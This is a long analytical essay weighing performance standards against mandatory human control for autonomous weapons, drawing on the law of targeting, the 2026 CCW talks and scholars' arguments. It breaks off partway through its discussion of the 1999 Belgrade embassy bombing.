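# Performance standards for autonomous weapons as an alternative to mandatory human control

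## Autonomous weapons, the law of targeting and rules on human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, and governments have been discussing in Geneva since 2014 whether such weapons need special rules. Most proposals would require a human to decide on, or control, each use of force. Such a human control rule forbids certain uses of force without that decision or control, however well the machine performs. The alternative is a performance standard, which permits autonomous attack only where the weapon has met a measured threshold, usually the performance of human operators at the same task.

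Suppose an army has a drone that patrols ten kilometres of road near the front and looks for tanks. In tests it mistook civilian lorries for tanks half as often as trained operators viewing the same images. Under a strict human control rule, the drone may find and follow a tank, but a person must approve the strike, whatever the test results. Under a performance standard, the drone may fire by itself, but only within its approved context, which means only at tanks, on that road, and in the weather and light in which the army tested it. The two rules differ in this case only because the drone did better than the operators. If it had done worse, both rules would have required a person to approve any attack.

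### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Phalanx gun on many warships is a familiar example. Its radar searches for incoming missiles, and once the crew has put it in automatic mode, it tracks and fires at whatever fits the pattern of an attack. The crew uses this mode because a missile skimming the sea leaves them only seconds to react. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone. It circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives into the radar sending them. The people who launch it choose the area but not the particular radar. Both weapons are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence, and the definition does not require a system that learns.

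The draft wording at the United Nations is close to this. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It added that a weapon still counts if a human has set the parameters of the target. The group revised the wording in 2026, and its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the new version at a transcribed UN meeting. He said a system is autonomous if the attackers name a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to strike. He contrasted this with a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The Harpy clearly meets the definition on that reading.

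Agreement on even this much took a long time. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) argued that the talks did not need a working definition. In July 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still began with the complaint that nobody could agree on what the term means.

### The law of targeting

Autonomous weapons already fall under international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, whether or not the proposed new rules are adopted. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified the Protocol but accepts the basic principles as customary law.

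Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight may not be attacked, and an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A tank or a warship is a military objective by its nature, whereas a bridge or a bus becomes one only through its location, purpose or use, and may cease to be one within the hour. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, describes in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Because the bus looks the same throughout, a weapon that recognises shapes perfectly could still hit it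 unlawfully.

Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It applies once the target is lawful. An army that may lawfully target a tank must still decide whether it may attack now, with this warhead, with a family in the house next door. The test is what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so an unforeseeable death does not make a strike unlawful, and a reckless strike that happens to kill nobody may still break the rule. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. The advantage also depends on the rest of the battle. Destroying a tank that blocks the only line of retreat gains the attacker more than destroying the same tank when it is out of fuel in a field.

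The duty to take precautions governs how an attack is planned and carried out. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose means that spare civilians. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves to be protected or the civilian harm would be excessive. A rifleman does most of this in the few seconds it takes to shoot. With a loitering munition, hours may pass between the officer's decision and the strike, so the duty to cancel is of little use unless a person or a machine can detect changes in the meantime, such as a school bus stopping beside the radar being targeted.

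### Forms of human control

People who call for human control have used the term for at least three arrangements, which differ considerably in how much they leave to the machine.

The most demanding form of human control is approval of each attack, in which the system proposes a target and a person authorises the strike. A weapon that can attack only in this way is not, strictly speaking, an autonomous weapon. A looser form is supervision with a veto, in which the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. For example, a ship's crew watches the Phalanx in automatic mode and can switch it off. How useful the veto is depends on how long the crew has to use it and what they can see, and it may be of very little use against a fast missile.

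The loosest form of human control sets limits in advance on target, area and time. For example, an officer decides that a munition may strike air-defence radars in a particular valley for the next two hours, and then does not intervene. A human control rule that accepts such limits comes close to a performance standard, which also approves a weapon for specified targets, places, conditions and durations. Under the human control rule, however, the limits must be tight enough for the officer to foresee what the weapon will encounter and judge whether striking it would be lawful, while under a performance standard they define where the test results can be relied on. The human control rule might therefore allow an officer to send a crude weapon with no test record for an hour over a patch of sea where only enemy warships sail, but forbid releasing a weapon with an excellent record in cities over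 a whole city for a month.

### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The phrase "meaningful human control", which dominates the debate, came from Article 36, a small British non-profit organisation. The group shares its name with the article of Additional Protocol I that requires a weapons review, a state's own legal check of a new weapon. In a 2013 paper on British policy, it asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), points out that the paper used the phrase first for something the government should promise to maintain, and a page later as the test for which weapons to rule out. By May 2014 diplomats in Geneva were using it as a term of art, and in 2023 it won more support among states that wanted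 a treaty.

The group never claimed that the adjective carried much content. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) called the phrase a placeholder, for which "sufficient" or "adequate" control might do as well, although "meaningful" has the advantage, for those who want it, of suggesting human dignity. The substance lay in four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
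- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

These elements interact. The broader a weapon's target profile, meaning the sensor data it treats as a sign of a target, the smaller the area and the shorter the time in which a commander should let it operate. Reliability is also on the list, so this version of human control already includes a performance requirement, although reliability alone is never enough.

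By 2024 states had produced a longer list, which the UN Secretary-General compiled in a report. Under it, humans should have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, exercise the judgment that the law requires, limit the tasks and targets, restrict duration, area and scale, be able to change the mission, and be able to switch the system off. Zamani objects that the list mixes legal requirements with engineering ones and fits some weapons badly. Nobody can recall certain munitions after launch, yet responsibility for them is fairly easy to assign because a person fired them. Control links also fail, as they repeatedly did for Russia's Uran-9 combat robot in Syria. Zamani concludes that the phrase works better as a guide to designing and reviewing weapons than as a rule for the battlefield. That seems right about the 2024 list but less fair to Article 36, whose questions already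 mostly concern design and review.

The United States refers to human judgment rather than control. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which sets up a review procedure for these weapons, uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American officials have said that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. In the Lieber Institute article, Zamani quotes them as saying that no single level of human judgment suits every context and that a computer might perform some functions better than a person. The objection has some merit, because an operator who taps "approve" on every target on a screen has formal control but exercises no judgment. Article 36's answer was that control is the means by which a person's judgment reaches the machine. An officer may think carefully before launching a weapon, but if it then behaves in ways nobody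 could predict, the officer's judgment has no effect on what it hits.

The choice of noun matters because the American phrase allows the appropriate level of human judgment at the moment of attack to be none, as a performance standard would.

A disagreement about the purpose of human control underlies the dispute over wording. Zamani distinguishes three views, which treat human control as a moral requirement tied to dignity, a way of keeping human agency first in operations, or a means of complying with the law. If control is only a means of compliance, evidence that a machine complies better than people do is a serious argument for letting the machine decide, but that evidence is irrelevant to someone who believes a human ought to make the decision to kill.

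### The November 2026 conference and what states wanted

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Talks on them take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. One protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had widely adopted them, which the ICRC (2026) cites as a precedent for acting early. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block any decision.

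The parties set up the group of government experts after informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From the end of 2023, the group's mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair's summary of the report is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. The elements include a characterisation of the weapons, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, provisions on accountability, and a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. The text that every state accepted therefore treats control as a means of compliance.

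Several delegations regretted what had been left out. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to exercise control. France listed gaps that bear directly on a performance standard: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and the technical features of testing and evaluation.

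The review conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, but their proposal failed.

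*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the draft changed. Early in the week, a majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the "protocol" had become "an instrument". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that wording. An hour and a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and left open whether the instrument would be binding.

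Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of his account comes from informal conversations around a closed meeting. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The evidence that the United States did so too is weaker, because the Associated Press attributes that accusation to activists.

According to the United Nations transcript from September, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans and claimed that autonomous weapons have large advantages from the standpoint of humanitarian law. It called human control important for compliance, but wanted each state to choose its own forms of it. The United States, in the same transcript, praised the agreed elements and asked for a multi-year mandate to work out in more detail how existing law applies. In an earlier submission to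 the UN, it had said that humanitarian law already supplies the framework of prohibitions and regulations. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the United States feared a treaty would hamper legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in the countries that obeyed it. Both governments therefore relied partly on the claim that these weapons can spare lives. A performance standard would require them to demonstrate this, but neither proposed a threshold in September.

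Other military powers were less blunt. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked for a mandate acceptable to all, and Britain asked for one that would preserve the consensus. France said it could accept negotiations but would work with whatever mandate could win agreement. Austria, Switzerland, South Africa and Panama wanted negotiations to begin.

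So did many others. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, said in August that more than 70 states backed the experts' text as a basis for negotiation. Midway through the conference, the coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had renewed their joint appeal for binding rules, also in August, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

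The ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. The experts' draft included neither rule. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people would not put civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, at serious risk. Tests could in principle provide evidence for or against this prediction. The ICRC also argues that such weapons would spread to police forces and armed groups, and this objection would stand even if the weapons performed perfectly in tests.

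States that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, in a forum where no single government has a veto, and Løvold thinks they now have to. In September Russia called other forums counterproductive. India, South Korea and South Africa warned against splitting the talks, although South Africa wanted negotiations. A treaty made elsewhere would bind only the states that joined it. In the meantime, each government applies the general law of targeting to its own autonomous weapons and decides for itself how much human control that law requires.

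## The case for a performance standard, premise by premise

The idea that autonomous weapons might spare civilians is older than the talks in Geneva. In 2013 the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argued for a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, instead of the ban that Human Rights Watch had demanded a few months earlier. He wanted the machines to follow the law of war better than soldiers do, without getting worse at their military task. He thought this was achievable in narrow situations, where a machine needs only the moral rules relevant to its mission, but "not soon and not easily". His laboratory had built a prototype, partly with US Army money, and tested it in simulation.

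Arkin (2015) gave more specific possible uses for such machines, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He had in mind high-intensity wars between states, not counterinsurgencies, where soldiers meet more civilians. He also said he would not oppose a ban if the machines proved unable to reduce civilian deaths.

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and then a professor of engineering at Duke University, wanted to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), her essay in Technology and Society, starts from two mistaken American attacks of the 1990s in which people made the decisions. She proposed that people certify both the target and the weapon. A senior commander would decide that a target is legitimate and under what conditions, and engineers would then have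 to show that the weapon is more likely than a human to identify and engage it correctly. In her view, cruise missiles already meet this standard when the target is a mapped building. For targets that move or appear during the fighting, the weapon would have to prove itself "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances", including at reacting to new events and respecting the rules of engagement. If a weapon ever did so, she wrote, armies would be obliged to use it.

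Lawyers came to a similar position from existing law. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), written at the US Naval War College, Schmitt and Thurnher maintained that autonomous weapons must not be held to a higher legal standard than weapons with human operators. They also found that the duty to choose means that spare civilians already requires a comparison between the two. Under that duty, an army may not use an autonomous weapon if it has a human-controlled one available that would do less civilian harm, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator.

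The law professors Anderson and Waxman made the most general version of the argument in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They wrote that what matters morally is the ability to behave consistently "to a specified level of performance", and that whether a machine or a human does so is secondary. They did not want a treaty to enforce this and preferred that states work out common norms through their own weapons reviews. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Anderson rejected even the moratorium that Arkin supported, arguing that nobody could say in practice when a highly automated weapon becomes autonomous and that the states with the most to give up would not join.

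In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), Shin-Shin Hua goes furthest, arguing that if future weapons go on learning in the field, human approval of their attacks might be unnecessary or even harmful. Hua adopts a test from another lawyer, Alan Schuller, which is whether the operator can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with the law. If so, nobody needs to supervise it after launch. Hua adds a duty to program the weapon for the best feasible compliance.

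### How demanding the standard is, and what passing it means

These proposals would permit different weapons. Suppose that 5 of every 100 attacks by trained operators hit an unlawful target. Under a parity standard, a weapon that also gets 5 wrong would pass. Peter Margulies, a lawyer whose work Hua discusses, accepts parity. In his view, the law would not require a human to intervene if the weapon could do the job "as well or better". Arkin wants the machine to do better than soldiers, so a weapon that gets 4 wrong would pass. Cummings wants a clear margin, but left its size to international standards that did not yet exist. A margin is useful in practice because it leaves some room for a weapon to do worse in the field than it did in the test.

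All these thresholds depend on how well people perform. If exhausted operators get 20 attacks in 100 wrong, a weapon that gets 19 wrong is better than they are but still very dangerous to release. An absolute threshold stays the same however badly soldiers perform. Anderson and Waxman want any weapon that selects its own targets to be capable of meeting the basic requirements of the law of war, and Schuller's test of predictable compliance is also absolute. Hua's additional duty compares the weapon with the best its engineers could make it. If it matches the operators at 5 errors but its engineers could reduce that to 2 without any military disadvantage, they have to do so.

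Writers also disagree about whether passing the test is enough. Arkin thought in 2015 that soldiers should stay on the battlefield beside the machines and that people should be able to override the machines while they operated, so his weapon would satisfy the looser kinds of human control as well as a performance standard. Cummings would also require safeguards against hacking. Hua treats reasonable predictability as nearly sufficient. Schmitt and Thurnher do not think a weapon even has to be good at discrimination, because one that cannot recognise civilians may lawfully attack a tank formation in a desert where there are none. A performance standard is an alternative to a human control rule only if passing it removes the need for a person's decision, since a government can have both rules if passing is merely necessary.

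Finally, meeting the standard might permit an army to use the weapon or oblige it to. Cummings asserts a duty to use it. Arkin says more cautiously that there may be a moral imperative, and compares it to the one Human Rights Watch saw in 2003 for using precision-guided munitions in cities. The rule that Schmitt and Thurnher rely on also seems to support a duty, since an army with two equally effective weapons must choose the one that spares civilians, and that may be the autonomous one. A duty is much harder to justify than a permission, because it leaves no room for a commander who distrusts the machine and implies that keeping a person in the decision wrongs the civilians who die as a result.

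### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step, but most of them rely on something like the following:

1. The rules of targeting exist to reduce wrongful harm.
2. In some contexts, machines can discriminate between lawful and unlawful targets at least as well as people can.
3. An army can show this before it uses the weapon.
4. In those contexts, requiring a human decision adds no protection worth its cost in lives.

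It follows that the law should let the weapon attack by itself in those contexts. Critics of autonomous weapons can resist this conclusion by rejecting any one of the premises, and they do not all reject the same one.

### The purpose of the rules, and dignity

Anderson and Waxman explicitly defend the first premise. They see compassion and restraint as means of protecting civilians, and do not think the law of war ultimately aims to make soldiers virtuous. If a machine protects civilians more reliably, they would welcome it. This is a little too simple as an account of the whole law, which Schmitt and Thurnher describe as a balance between humanity and a state's interest in fighting effectively. Rules that aimed only at reducing harm would forbid every attack. The premise can still hold, however, because it concerns only wrongful harm.

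The objection from dignity is more serious. Anderson and Waxman attribute its fullest version to the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who holds that only a moral agent, a being with a conscience and the capacity for moral judgment, should decide to kill. A soldier who aims at someone can recognise a fellow human being and hesitate, while a machine registers sensor data that fit a profile. On this view, killing by machine wrongs the person killed even if the machine never makes a mistake. The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, likewise bases the case for a ban on fundamental moral principles, which she says states may not reinterpret to suit a new technology.

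Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, concede that something may be lost when a machine decides to take a life. They reply that dignity has to give way at some point if the machine clearly kills fewer people and does less damage. This is a good reply to anyone who counts dignity as one value among several. But a machine that only matches human operators saves no additional lives, so nothing offsets the loss of dignity. The reply therefore supports a threshold like Cummings's rather than parity with human operators.

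The reply will not persuade anyone who holds the principle absolutely. Anderson and Waxman concede that one either accepts such a principle or does not. Those who accept it still have to explain why it does not rule out a good deal of ordinary warfare. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that pilots routinely fire at aircraft far beyond visual range, and nobody seriously calls the missiles unlawful. Defenders of the principle could answer that the pilot at least chose the aircraft, but then the requirement is that a person choose the target, not that anyone see the victim. The objection also has little bearing on weapons that shoot down incoming missiles or uncrewed drones, because it concerns the dignity of human targets.

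### Whether machines can match people anywhere

The second premise only has to hold in some contexts, and in the easiest ones it is trivially true. In Schmitt and Thurnher's desert, neither the machine nor the soldier has any civilians to hit by mistake. The premise is not trivial on a road that carries both tanks and lorries, where it is disputed whether any machine already outperforms trained people. Cummings's verdict that machine vision was too unreliable dates from 2019.

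Her example of success does not help much. She says a Tomahawk cruise missile strikes a mapped building far more accurately than a pilot does. But people have already chosen the building, so a Tomahawk used this way is a better means of delivery, not an autonomous weapon.

In the 2012 report that Arkin was answering, Human Rights Watch argued that machines would lack the human qualities needed to assess a person's intentions. Assessing intentions matters most in wars where fighters wear no uniform and may look like farmers until they pick up a weapon. Anderson and Waxman regard the claim that machines will never be able to do this as an unfounded prediction about decades of technology. Arkin replies partly by proposing to keep robots out of the hardest wars and partly by pointing to what people do badly. A robot has no fear or anger, can quickly combine information from many sensors, and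 need not shoot first to save itself. He also hopes that robots would avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already believes. In 1988, for example, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

The *Vincennes* is a fair example of people misreading good data, though a machine could not have identified the aircraft as an airliner from the altitude reading alone. Arkin's point about self-preservation is weaker than it looks, because the operator of a remote drone is also safe and can hold fire even if that means losing the drone. Cummings recognises this, and adds that remote operators still make biased judgments and receive more information than they can absorb in the time. Autonomy itself therefore has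 a narrower advantage than a comparison with frightened infantrymen suggests.

### Showing it in advance

Critics of the third premise can cite one of the standard's own advocates. Cummings wrote in Technology and Society that nobody had worked out how to show that an autonomous system outperforms people at a complex task where lives are at stake, and that engineers did not know how to test for its possible errors. Her example was image-recognition software tested in a simulator on a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine, first in normal positions and then in odd ones, such as lying on one side. The software misidentified vehicles in the odd positions. A bus on its side is rare in traffic but not on a battlefield, where armies keep meeting situations that nobody has tested.

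A weapon that keeps learning in use creates a further problem, because after a month of operations the version choosing targets is somewhat different from the one the army tested. Even its developers may be unable to predict what it will do. Hua accepts this and would focus on design and testing, including trials with many different operators, because some will trust the machine too much and others will override it whenever it does something unfamiliar.

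The most promising reply is to narrow the claim. Anderson and Waxman expect responsible states to begin with hard rules, such as a ban on firing when the weapon detects any human within a certain distance of the target. Such a rule is stricter than the law, which tolerates some civilian harm, but it is much easier to test. Engineers have to show that the weapon detects people, but not that it can tell who they are or judge how many deaths would be justified to destroy a tank. An army could also freeze the software after the trials.

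Each of these restrictions gives up some of the promised benefit. A weapon that never fires near people will pass over many lawful targets, and an enemy can protect a tank by posting a man beside it. Freezing the software removes the ability to adapt, which is Hua's reason for expecting learning weapons to do so well. The third premise is most plausible for limited machines, but the hope that machines will fight more humanely than soldiers depends on machines that would be much harder to test.

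Anderson and Waxman (2017) treat Arkin's claim as a hypothesis that people should test by trying to build such machines, which gives them an argument against banning research. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots* they called it "morally wrong not to seek such gains as can be had". The argument has force against a ban on development, which Human Rights Watch wanted. It has much less force against a human control rule, under which an army may still build the weapon and test it without letting it attack anyone.

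### What a human decision adds

The fourth premise does not follow from the second. A machine may make fewer mistakes than a person working alone, and fewer still when a person checks its choices. If the machine gets 3 attacks in 100 wrong and an operator who reviews its choices stops one of them, human approval reduces wrongful attacks from 3 in 100 to 2. Whether that reduction justifies requiring human approval depends on the drawbacks of requiring it.

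One drawback of mandatory human control is delay. Anderson and Waxman (2017) observe that the longer the gap between identifying a target and striking it, the greater the chance that it has moved or that civilians have come near. They mention the 2011 war in Libya, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit fast-moving vehicles accurately among civilians in towns. But the remedy there was to ask the Americans for drones, which had human operators, so faster strikes did not require autonomy. Human approval also depends on a communication link that the enemy can jam. Schmitt and Thurnher warn that an army forbidden to use an accurate autonomous weapon may lawfully turn to a human-controlled weapon that kills more civilians, provided the harm is not excessive.

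The person may also make the decision worse. Hua imagines a weapon that plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians, and a supervisor who switches to target Y because it looks more obviously lawful. In the printed example, the strike on Y kills fewer than ten people, which would make the override a success; the argument requires it to kill more. Even with that correction, Hua has only stipulated that the machine is right and the supervisor wrong. Margulies is more careful and calls it an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or adds to the risk. Researchers could test this by comparing the machine alone with the machine and a human reviewer together. Showing that the machine outperforms a human operator working without it would not establish the fourth premise.

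### Responsibility and refusal

Human decisions may serve purposes that error rates do not measure, such as ensuring that someone can answer for a wrongful attack. Suppose a weapon operating within its approved context destroys a bus full of civilians. Nobody can expect the soldier who launched it to have understood its software. The programmers may have been careless, but careless design is usually a product liability matter, not a war crime. The planners could not know exactly what the weapon would do. Anderson and Waxman (2017) describe this gap in responsibility fairly before trying to close it, and Hua notes that international criminal law generally holds people responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee.

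Arkin answers that a human must always bear ultimate responsibility, as with any other weapon, although in a case like the bus it is hard to say which human. Schmitt and Thurnher point to the people who decide to launch the weapon in a given place and who set its limits. Anderson and Waxman question how much this matters, because prosecuting individuals is only one way to enforce the law of war. They argue that the law has its greatest effect when it binds a whole side, through how that side plans its operations and the consequences it faces for violations. They think it would be a mistake to give up real reductions in harm so that there is always somebody to put on trial. Their argument is persuasive if someone actually holds states accountable, which is far from certain when the state is powerful.

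A performance standard would close part of the accountability gap. An officer who sends the weapon outside its approved context, or an official who approves it on faked results, has done something specific that investigators can prove. The gap remains for the errors that the standard allows. If the tests predicted 3 wrongful attacks in 100 and the weapon makes 3, everyone may have followed the rules. Some of this gap exists already, because soldiers who make reasonable mistakes are not criminals either. But a court can ask whether a soldier's mistake was reasonable, and sometimes the answer is no. People who value accountability mainly as a deterrent might accept a lower error rate in place of accountability, but test results would not satisfy people who think that somebody owes the victims an answer.

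A person can also refuse an order. Soldiers must disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and Human Rights Watch feared that a dictator could turn emotionless robots on his own people without worrying that the troops would change sides. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that emotions have also led to atrocities, and cite Rwanda, the Balkans, Darfur and Afghanistan. That is true of soldiers' behavior in general, but the objection concerns criminal orders. A performance test assumes that the commander wants to hit lawful targets, so a machine that passes because it never mistakes a school for a barracks would also reliably hit schools if ordered to.

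Arkin lists the military's possible reluctance to let robots refuse orders among the objections he has to meet, so building refusal into the machine may not be realistic. A human control rule may not solve the problem either. A massacre with rifles requires many soldiers to cooperate, whereas one willing operator can approve strike after strike on a screen. A ruler who intends to commit a massacre is also unlikely to respect either rule. The human control rule helps mainly if it keeps such weapons out of his arsenal.

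### The number of attacks

The argument so far concerns the error rate per attack, but the harm to civilians also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose an army with human operators carries out 100 attacks, of which 5% are wrongful. It then fields autonomous weapons that get only 3% wrong but let it attack three times as often. The weapons pass the test, but wrongful attacks rise from 5 to 9 because the army now carries out 300 attacks.

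If every wrongful attack does the same harm, total harm rises whenever the number of attacks grows by a larger factor than the old error rate divided by the new one. Here that factor is 5 divided by 3, so total harm rises if attacks increase by more than two-thirds. Tripling is only an illustration, but there is reason to expect some increase, because a shortage of trained people limits how often an army can attack and autonomy relaxes that limit. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that it takes at least 55 people to operate a single Predator drone, and note that more autonomous systems generally need fewer. Arkin mentions force multiplication among the benefits the military expects.

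Anderson and Waxman answer a related objection, that safer and more precise weapons make governments more willing to go to war. They say that withholding such weapons would use endangered soldiers and civilians as hostages to pressure political leaders. They add that force is sometimes needed to stop aggression or atrocities, and that the amount of war depends far more on politics and diplomacy than on the choice of weapons. The hostage argument has less force here, because the people at risk in the additional 200 attacks might not have been attacked if the army had kept its human operators.

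A better reply is that the effect on civilians depends on what the additional attacks replace. The machines in the example make 291 lawful attacks and 9 wrongful ones. Human operators with a 5% error rate would need about 306 attacks to make as many lawful ones, and about 15 would be wrongful. If the army would have attacked the same targets anyway, with operators or cruder means such as artillery, the machines have spared civilians. If it attacks these targets only because the machines make it easier, the attacks add to the harm, and the military gain has to justify that. The law of proportionality does not settle whether it does, because the law applies to each attack separately and does not limit the total harm.

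A performance standard could include such a ceiling. At an error rate of 3%, an army could make 166 attacks for every 100 it made before and still expect fewer than 5 to be wrongful. None of the proposals described here includes a ceiling. A human control rule doesn't either, though it slows an army down as long as each attack needs someone's attention. It slows the army less if the army trains more operators or gives each of them less time to decide.

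## What "at least as good as a human" means

A performance standard needs a human error rate to compare the machine with, and people do not have just one. Suppose the army with the road-patrolling drone shows its crews pictures of civilian vehicles. A crew at the end of a night shift mistakes 5% of them for tanks, while a rested crew mistakes 2%. These mistakes are false positives, in which someone treats a person or object they may not lawfully attack as a target. The drone's own rate is 3%, so it passes against the tired crew and fails against the rested one. Over 1,000 civilian vehicles it would make 30 such mistakes, compared with 50 for the tired crew and 20 for the rested crew. (Whether 30 is acceptable also depends on how many real tanks each of them misses.)

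The result also depends on the test conditions. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, the military's AI targeting system, Maven, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. People also see poorly in fog, so the useful comparison is with analysts viewing the same foggy images.

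A system's accuracy in one setting may be a poor guide to its accuracy in another. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, cite a security scanner that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95% accuracy, and they think its military use is clear. But the scanner checks people as they pass through a doorway or turnstile, which is much easier than spotting a rifle across a field. A standard of "at least as good as a human" is therefore incomplete until it names an approved context and a comparator, meaning the human or group of humans whose performance sets the threshold.

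### Which humans to compare with

The legal scholars Trabucco and Heller complain that nobody has compared soldiers and machines systematically. They propose breaking each legal duty into tasks and testing both soldiers and machines on each task. To spare a parked lorry full of building supplies, for example, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a lorry and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is not carrying ammunition. This is a good idea, because a single average could hide the fact that a machine is excellent at telling lorries from tanks but very bad at judging what a lorry is carrying.

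The natural comparator seems to be the average operator in field conditions, who would otherwise decide whether to fire. Those conditions can badly impair judgement. Trabucco and Heller collect research on the effects of noise, heat, lost sleep and multitasking. A tank gunner, for example, has to identify vehicles while working the gun and listening to the commander. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. In Afghanistan, American soldiers once mistook a group of girls cutting grass for armed men. They thought the girls' sickles were guns, and the girls were not wearing their headscarves because they were using them to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one girl and injured four.

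The army controls many of the conditions that affect this comparator, including how long shifts last and how much training crews get, so an army that neglects its crews has an easier threshold to meet.

A well-trained, rested operator sets a higher standard and is easier to reproduce in a test. But if the army has no rested crews to send, rejecting the drone means 50 mistakes per 1,000 vehicles instead of 30. The legal duty to take feasible precautions suggests comparing the drone with the best crew the army could feasibly assign. The drone would then have to meet the 2% threshold if the army could rest its crews by shortening shifts, but only the 5% threshold if they were exhausted because the front was collapsing. The drawback is that the threshold would depend on a claim about staffing that outsiders can hardly check.

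Measuring human performance by the error rate of past strikes would avoid artificial tests, but no one has a proper record of that rate. Trabucco and Heller, citing the analyst Larry Lewis, write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war. That cannot be true of all civilian casualties, because insurgents caused most of them, so the figure presumably covers only those caused by American or allied forces. It is not an error rate either, because to calculate one, an army would also need to know how often its soldiers saw a civilian and correctly held fire, which they rarely report.

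Lawyers compare a decision with what a "reasonable commander" would have decided with the information available at the time. This works for judging a single decision afterwards, but it does not yield an error rate to compare a machine against. A reasonable commander sometimes attacks the wrong target, and no court has had to say how often. A panel of officers could review a machine's decisions one by one and count the unreasonable ones. That would at least catch mistakes no competent person would make, which a plain error rate does not separate from other mistakes.

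### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The two mistaken attacks that Cummings discussed in Technology and Society are useful for finding out which human step a better machine would replace.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a military procurement agency about 300 metres away. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, gave the Chinese government the official American explanation, which China did not accept. An intelligence officer had the agency's street address but not its coordinates, so he estimated the building's position from house numbers on parallel streets, wrongly assuming that all the streets were numbered the same way. Satellite images showed no flag or seal on the building he picked.

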